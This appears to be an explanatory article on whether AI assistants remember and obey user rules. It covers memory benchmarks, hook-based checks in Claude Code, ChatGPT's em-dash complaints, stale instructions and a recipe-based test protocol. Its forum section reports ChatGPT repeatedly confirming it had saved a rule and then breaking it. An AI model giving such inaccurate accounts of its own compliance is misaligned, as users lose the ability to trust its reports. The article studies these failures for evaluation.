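PraxisMemBench seems to give the opposite answer, since its agent did very well once it had the right memories. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. The researchers accepted a PraxisMemBench task only if an independent tester could complete it with just the necessary memories, which removed tasks that are too hard even with perfect memory. The June tasks came from corrections that agents had already violated, and only from preferences that had come up at least twice, which favours rules that are hard for agents to follow. So neither figure is a good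 estimate of how often an ordinary user's rule fails because of memory.

### Rules that a program enforces

The last row of the table comes from a method that turns a correction into a check that the agent must pass. Each rule gets a condition for when it applies, an instruction for the agent, and a program that looks for violations. If the program finds one, it stops the agent and describes the problem, and the agent tries again. Claude Code's hooks make this possible. In Anthropic's example, a hook checks a command before it runs and blocks it if it would delete files.

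This is the only condition in which the agent gets feedback on what it did wrong and up to three retries. That is fair for a product, but it means the extra 15 or 16 points don't come just from storing the rule in a better form.

The researchers also tested the method, then called TRACE, with simulated users who corrected the agents during a learning phase. They compared it with no memory and with three memory systems: Mem0, Hindsight and ReMe-Light. On the coding tasks, agents without memory violated the preference every time. With TRACE, they violated it in 37.6% of tasks of a familiar kind and 2.0% of tasks of an unfamiliar kind. A method that learns from corrections should normally do better on familiar tasks, so the unfamiliar ones probably needed rules that were easier to check. On unfamiliar reasoning tasks from another benchmark, the violation rate was still 97.0%. The researchers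 attribute this to constraints that no learned rule covered.

As with IFEval's checks, a program can enforce only what it can detect. In June, all 47 rules in the researchers' library had a check that could stop the agent. In October, the researchers revised the method, renamed it TellOnce and used 31 rules to test the step that writes the checks. That step rejected the 19 rules that can't be judged reliably. Only eight of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed all its test cases.

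One of the June checks enforces the wrong rule. The user wanted the agent to delete log files at the end of a project. Instead, the check blocks, at any point in the project, commands that mention text or log files with certain numbered names. It would apparently block `cat report_2026.txt`, which only displays a file.

The October tests found few errors of this kind. In 176 test cases, the checks raised one false alarm and missed two violations, if "positive" in the paper means a violation. A model that judged less clear-cut rules raised two false alarms in 24 harmless cases. But one false alarm in 88 harmless cases is a rate of about 1.1%. At that rate, if only one command in a thousand breaks the rule, the checks would wrongly block about 11 commands for every violation they block.

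Evidence from daily use is thin. Victor Del Puerto, a programmer who runs such checks on his own Claude Code, wrote in *a month of scars* (2026) that half of the checks' activity came from one hook with documented false positives. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Memory Reminds; Only Runtime Checks Enforce* (2026), an AI-written article, reports later figures from his logs. One hook, a deliberately broad ban on a risky way of writing Python files, reduced the resulting errors from 47 to none, but 92% of the commands it blocked would have worked. He estimated that the hook prevented four to six errors in 24 days.

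Zhou, Guo and colleagues give no comparable rate for wrong blocks during the tasks. Agents completed about as many coding tasks with TRACE as without memory, so wrong blocks can't have caused many tasks to fail. In the October version, the agent can also appeal a check once before delivering its answer.

### Tracing a result to one memory

Comparing results with memory on and off can show that the memory as a whole caused a gain, provided nothing else changes, but not that a particular instruction did. If the Zurich user's budget contains francs only when memory is on, the assistant may have saved the instruction, or it may have copied the format of an old budget in its memory.

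A closer test would delete only the note about francs and repeat the probe. Xue and colleagues propose this kind of experiment for future work, along with replacing or corrupting a note. If the assistant stops adding francs, the note was necessary. If it still adds them, it may have stored the rule in a second place, or it may add francs for anyone who lives in Zurich. Running the same probe with memory off would help distinguish these explanations.

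*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers, offers a less demanding but weaker check. After each task, a separate copy of the agent reviews the conversation and labels each memory the agent received as violated, having shaped the work, not applicable, or having no visible effect. In one example, the agent charged a test order as 12.5, and the reviewer found that this broke a stored rule. After the user switched on enforcement, the agent recorded the amount as 1250 cents. The "shaped" label is only the reviewer's opinion, since nobody has run the task without that memory.

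Comparing two memory systems is harder than comparing one system switched on and off, because each system changes what the user does next. In the October experiments by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, a simulated user corrected the agent based on what it had done. An agent that happened to follow a preference during the learning phase received no correction to save, so it had no record of the rule when it needed it later. The systems therefore received different corrections, even though the researchers gave them all the same tasks in the same order.

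*Why Bother Me Again?* partly deals with this by requiring that the simulated user can respond to every way the assistant might behave. The responses also have to be realistic. Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared their method of simulating users with the records of five real researchers. It was good at predicting when a person would correct the agent, but its correction matched the person's actual preference in only 67% of cases. When the correction doesn't match, a memory system can save it perfectly and still learn a rule that the real user never gave.

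## Failures in deployed assistants and a test that tells them apart

Researchers who compare memory systems can choose the model, read the logs and start from an empty memory, but someone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually sees only the replies and a page of saved memories. The best-known complaint about a standing instruction in such a product is that ChatGPT kept using em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing, after users told it to stop.

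### The em dash

In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer wrote that the dashes were back "two drafts later" after each reminder. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, another user reported that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed it had understood and saved the rule, then kept breaking it in the same conversation. The rule was almost certainly still in the model's input, so better memory wouldn't have helped. Someone else in that forum thread selected a sentence with an em dash and asked ChatGPT to remove the dash, but the new version also had one.

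In one forum member's small experiment, GPT-4o used 5 and 8 em dashes in two attempts with no rule against them. Another assistant, Monday, was given a strongly worded ban and used none in two attempts. Because both the assistant and the prompt changed, the experiment can't show which made the difference. Another member posted ChatGPT's explanation, which attributed the em dashes to its training and contained two more. A chatbot can't inspect its training, so its explanation isn't evidence of the cause.

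On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed a ban on em dashes if users put it in their custom instructions. Digital Trends quotes his post: "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT had previously ignored the instruction. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't reduced em dashes by default, and that some users had replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still breaking the rule. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write a public apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained an em dash.

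OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) make the more modest claim that GPT-5.1, released two days before Altman's post, follows custom instructions "more reliably". According to the notes, changes to custom instructions affected only new conversations until November 7, 2025. Before then, if a user added the ban and went back to an open chat, the ban did not apply there, which may explain some older complaints.

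OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, so Altman's statement is about a model that users can no longer choose. That same month, Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, published a controlled test of the ban. Four models wrote essays under three conditions: without any rule, with a ban on formatting such as headings and bullet points, and with an added ban on em dashes. They used this many em dashes per 1,000 words:

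| Model | No rule | No formatting | No formatting, no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

Despite the explicit ban, GPT-4.1 still used em dashes at a third of the rate it did without the ban. In longer essays of about 5,000 words, the rate fell only by half, from 14.03 to 6.97 per 1,000 words. The two newer models in the table used none, but the samples were small. If each model wrote ten essays under the ban, as in Freeburg's main experiment, a model that used em dashes in one essay out of four would still have about a 6% chance of writing ten without any.

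Freeburg used the API and put the ban in the same message as the request. The test therefore measures whether a model obeys a ban included in its prompt, but it doesn't cover the ChatGPT setting that Altman described.

GPT-5.4 also rarely used em dashes even without a rule against them. It wrote 0.75 per 1,000 words in this experiment and 1.43 in the main one, while eight published essays by people averaged 3.23. If the dashes occur at random, the chance that a 300-word reply contains none is e^(−0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 80% at the lower rate and 65% at the higher one. For GPT-4.1 it is only 3% to 4%. A user who banned em dashes and then switched to GPT-5.4 would see mostly replies without them and might credit the ban, but most of those replies would have had none anyway.

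In 2026, OpenAI announced further improvements in following instructions but gave no figures for them. It said that updates in January and February made ChatGPT Voice better at following instructions. The January update also fixed a bug that sometimes made Voice repeat the user's custom instructions back, so in those cases the instructions had evidently reached the model. In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant had become more likely to meet all the requirements of a request with several.

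Complaints have continued. On November 28, *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire ...* (Claessens, 2026) introduced a video on the French technology site Clubic about ChatGPT forgetting rules such as "be brief" and "never use bullet lists".

### Rules that vanish and rules that linger

Some users report that an assistant followed their rules for a long time and then stopped. In *Silent Persona Reversion and Instructional Memory Failure During Extended Session*, a forum user set a tone, a format and a list of banned phrases. The assistant followed them for dozens of exchanges, then went back to corporate phrasing in the same session. It still broke the rules after the user restated them, so the failure can't be explained only by early messages dropping out of the model's input as the session grew. Zhu and Yuan found only a small decline over 50 turns, which suggests that such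 sudden reversals are unusual.

A product can also leave a rule out on purpose. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has answered some common questions with Fast answers, which don't use past chats or memory. OpenAI's first example is "Show me the Seven Wonders of the World", which a chatbot is likely to answer with a list. OpenAI reserves Fast answers for questions that don't need a personalised response, but a user who has said "never use bullet points" presumably meant those questions too. The announcement doesn't mention custom instructions, so a ban on bullet points stored there may still apply. Users can turn Fast answers off.

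Another OpenAI feature, from October 2025, moves less important saved memories into the background, based on how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the subject. A year-old instruction about bullet points would probably rank low on both counts, even though the user still expects the chatbot to follow it.

The opposite problem, in which an assistant keeps following an outdated instruction, is harder to notice. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes an AI tool that collects research for him. In 2025 he told it to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and for months the tool filtered it out. He never saw an error. Colleagues kept emailing him papers that the tool should have found, and eventually he read its memory file.

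The tool followed his rule, which he had never changed or withdrawn. He had only stopped wanting the result. This is an implied change like the ones in STALE and HorizonBench, but there was no event from which the tool could detect it. He could have found the rule earlier by running the same search with and without the memory file and comparing the two lists of papers.

Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, reports two similar experiences with stored facts. He once asked a chatbot to simulate some investments for fun. Almost six months later, when he was planning real ones, it told him how much one of the imaginary stocks had gained. Gemini also brought a fictional country from an old writing project into an unrelated one. He warns that a chatbot may also keep an old style rule next to a new one and switch between them, though he doesn't report this happening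 to him. OpenAI said in June 2026 that its new version of memory reduces stale and contradictory entries.

### Eight kinds of failure

These cases and the earlier tests fit into eight groups:

| What goes wrong | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't save the rule | A model failed to save 7 of 120 lasting instructions | Controlled test (Zhou, Guo and colleagues) |
| The product saves it in altered words | The same model apparently changed the meaning of 8 more | Controlled test (Zhou, Guo and colleagues) |
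| The product doesn't supply it | ChatGPT's Fast answers don't use memory | Company statement (OpenAI) |
| The model has the rule and ignores it | GPT-4.1 used em dashes despite a ban in the same message | Controlled test (Freeburg) |
| The model follows it, then drops it | Banned phrases came back after dozens of exchanges | One user's report |
| The model follows part of it | GPT-4 met 91.9% of constraints, but every constraint in only 78.8% of instructions | Controlled test (Ferraz and colleagues) |
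| The model follows it where it doesn't apply | Gemini 3 Pro used 86.5% of the unsuitable preferences in formal messages | Controlled test (Yoon and colleagues) |
| The model follows it after it has lapsed | A tool kept filtering out papers that its user now wanted | One user's report (Illingworth) |

None of the controlled tests in the table used a commercial chatbot app with its own memory. Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT with its own memory in 2024, but only with questions about facts. The users' reports come from real products, but each describes a single case, and readers usually can't tell from it what caused the failure.

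### A recipe rule with two parts

A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure without access to the product's internals. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Never use bullet points, and put the cost per serving at the end of every recipe." The first half applies to every reply, while the second applies only when the chatbot gives a recipe.

A suitable probe is "How do I make lentil soup for four?" It asks for a recipe without mentioning lists or money. Many chatbots would put bullets in front of the ingredients and leave out the cost, so a reply that follows the rule should stand out. The rubric has four criteria:

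| Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The reply gives ingredients and steps for lentil soup | Judge |
| No line begins with a bullet mark | Program |
| The reply gives the cost of one serving | Program to find amounts of money, judge to confirm |
| No ingredient or step comes after the cost | Judge |

Under the first criterion, a reply such as "What do you have in the cupboard?" doesn't count as following the ban on bullets. To check the second, the program needs the reply's original text, because the app displays a hyphen or asterisk as a dot, which may be lost when the reply is copied from the screen. The tester also has to decide in advance whether to allow numbered steps. The literal reading allows them, because the user banned only bullet points. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to mix text with visual and interactive elements, which a program that reads only text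 could miss. Saving a screenshot of each reply helps the tester catch them.

A program alone can't check the cost, because "About €1.50 each" meets the third criterion without the words "per serving", while "€6 for the whole pot" contains an amount but doesn't meet it. The fourth criterion only restricts what follows the cost, so a reply that omits the cost passes it and loses only the point for the third. The fourth criterion also allows a closing question such as "Would you like a side dish with that?", because the user asked for the cost at the end of the recipe, not at the end of the reply.

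Two more probes test scope and withdrawal. "How long does lentil soup keep in the fridge?" is about food but doesn't ask for a recipe, so the answer should have neither bullets nor a cost per serving. To test withdrawal, the user says in a separate session, "You can stop giving the cost per serving." The tester then repeats the original probe in a new session, and the recipe should have no bullets and no cost per serving.

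### Running the test

For each run, the tester does the following:

1. Start with an empty memory and no old chats. Note the date, plan, model and settings. ChatGPT has a control for using more or fewer headers and lists, which should stay at its default because it does half of the rule's work.
2. State the rule once, in a conversation that is mainly about something else, and leave the chat.
3. Open the memory page and copy exactly what it says about the rule. Asking the chatbot whether it has saved the rule isn't enough, as the forum user with the em dashes discovered. If nothing is there, look again later, because some products update their memory with a delay.
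4. Open a new session, ask the probe and save the whole reply.
5. Delete the memories and the chats, then start again.

The last step takes the most time, but if you plant the rule once and ask the probe 40 times, the product saves the rule only once. If it saves the rule badly, all 40 replies suffer from the same mistake, and if it saves it well, you can't tell from the test how often saving fails. Deleting the chats also matters, because ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that remain in the history.

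A compromise is to plant the rule ten times and ask four probes each time. The four replies after one planting will resemble each other, so they provide less information than four independent runs. If ρ is the correlation between them, 40 such runs are worth about

40 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, that is only 16.

Each probe can also change the memory that the next one relies on. Since August 2026, ChatGPT users can avoid this by starting a temporary chat and choosing to let it use the account's memories and custom instructions, because temporary chats don't create new memories. OpenAI doesn't mention searching past chats in its description of this option, so the tester should compare a few replies from temporary chats with replies from ordinary ones.

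The test also needs two comparison runs. The floor run uses the same probe without the rule. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat with default settings works for this, since it uses neither memory nor custom instructions. The ceiling run puts the rule and the probe in the same message: "Never use bullet points, and put the cost per serving at the end of every recipe. How do I make lentil soup for four?"

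All the runs should take place over the same few days, in mixed order. OpenAI changed the model behind everyday chats at least four times between late May and early October 2026. It said the May 28 update produced fewer "bullet-heavy responses", which would raise the floor for this rule. Comparing a floor measured in April with a test run in June could therefore make an ineffective rule look successful. A long day of testing may also reach the usage limit. In July, OpenAI described a smaller model, not listed in the model menu, that took over when users reached their limit.

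### What 22 passes out of 40 mean

It is best to score the two halves of the rule separately. Hardly any chatbot gives the cost per serving unprompted, so the floor for that half should be close to zero, but some recipes have no bullets anyway. Suppose that, with 40 runs of each kind, the ban on bullets gives these results (the figures are invented):

| Run | Passes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 12 of 40 | 0.30 |
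| Test | 22 of 40 | 0.55 |
| Ceiling | 38 of 40 | 0.95 |

The test result alone suggests that the rule works slightly more than half the time. But 12 replies in 40 would have passed without it. The share of the possible effect that survived the trip to the new session is

R = (test − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (22 − 12) / (38 − 12) = 10/26 ≈ 0.38.

There is a simple way to interpret R. Suppose the rule reaches a share a of the new sessions, where the model then behaves as in the ceiling runs, and that it behaves as in the floor runs everywhere else. The expected pass rate is then

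test = a × ceiling + (1 − a) × floor,

and solving for a gives R. On that assumption, the rule arrived in about 38% of sessions. But the same 22 passes would also occur if the rule arrived every time and the model followed it half-heartedly, so R can't locate the failure by itself.

It is also imprecise. If F, T and C are the three shares, and each has the variance V = p(1 − p)/40, the approximate standard error is

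SE(R) = √(V_T + R² V_C + (1 − R)² V_F) / (C − F) ≈ 0.14.

The range within two standard errors is about 0.10 to 0.67, so the tester can say that the rule probably had some effect and that much of it was lost, but not whether a tenth or two thirds survived. Halving the uncertainty would take about 160 runs of each kind. These figures assume independent runs, so four probes per planting would widen the range further.

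The ratio is useless when the floor is close to the ceiling. With 34, 36 and 38 passes, R would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.58. In Freeburg's main experiment, GPT-5.4 used no bullets, headings or bold type in its essays even without a rule, so essays would not show whether that model was following the bullet-point rule. Recipes are a better choice, but a floor run is needed to confirm that.

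The ceiling may not be the highest possible score either. Digital Trends reported that the em dash fix worked only through ChatGPT's settings and that a ban in the prompt might not be enough. If that is true of a product, the test runs could score higher than the ceiling runs, and R would exceed 1. A fourth set of runs is therefore worth adding, with the rule in the custom instructions and the probe in a new chat. In ChatGPT, these runs give the model the user's exact words and don't depend on what the product saved.

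### From the results to the cause

The memory page and the different runs together point to a likely cause:

| What the tester finds | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| No rule on the memory page, and test runs near the floor | The product didn't save it |
| A changed rule on the page, and replies that fit the changed version | The product altered it |
| The correct rule on the page, test runs near the floor, and custom-instruction runs near the ceiling | The product didn't supply it |
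| The correct rule on the page, with test and custom-instruction runs both far below the ceiling | The model had it and ignored it |
| Ceiling runs that often fail | The model doesn't follow this rule reliably even when it has just read it |
| The first recipe in a session passes and the fifth fails | The model dropped it |
| No bullets but no cost, or a cost but also bullets | The model followed part of it, or the product saved only part |
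| A cost per serving in the answer about the fridge | The model followed it out of scope |
| A cost per serving after the user withdrew that half | The rule outlived its withdrawal |

A longer session with several consecutive recipe requests shows whether the model drops the rule. For the last row, the tester can check the memory page again. If the old rule is still there, the product didn't process the withdrawal. If it's gone, the model may have found the rule, or an old recipe with a cost, in a past chat.

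The hardest failures to tell apart are a rule that the product didn't give the model and a rule that the model ignored. A model may take custom instructions more seriously than a saved memory, so if it follows the rule only as a custom instruction, that doesn't prove it never received the memory. In ChatGPT, the list of sources under a reply can help. If the list includes the saved rule and the reply still uses bullets, the model probably had the rule and ignored it. The rule's absence from the list proves little, because OpenAI says the list may be incomplete.

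Sorting the test runs by what the product saved can also resolve an ambiguous result like the 22 passes. Suppose the memory page had the correct rule after 16 of the 40 plantings and nothing after the other 24. If 15 of those 16 runs passed and 7 of the other 24 did, the pass rates are 94% and 29%, almost exactly the ceiling and the floor. The product's failure to save the rule would then explain nearly all of the loss. But if the correct rule was on the page all 40 times, saving can't be the problem, and the tester should look at supply and the model.

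Finally, the tester can ask, "What instructions have I given you about how to answer?" This question belongs in a separate session, because asking it in the probe's session would bring up the rule. A correct answer shows that the rule is stored and can reach a conversation, but not that it reached the one about soup, because a question about instructions is much more likely to trigger a search for them.

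A wrong or empty answer is even weaker evidence. In Zhu and Yuan's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed rules it wouldn't list. Illingworth found the line about peer review by reading the file, and he writes that asking his tool to state its rules would not have revealed it.
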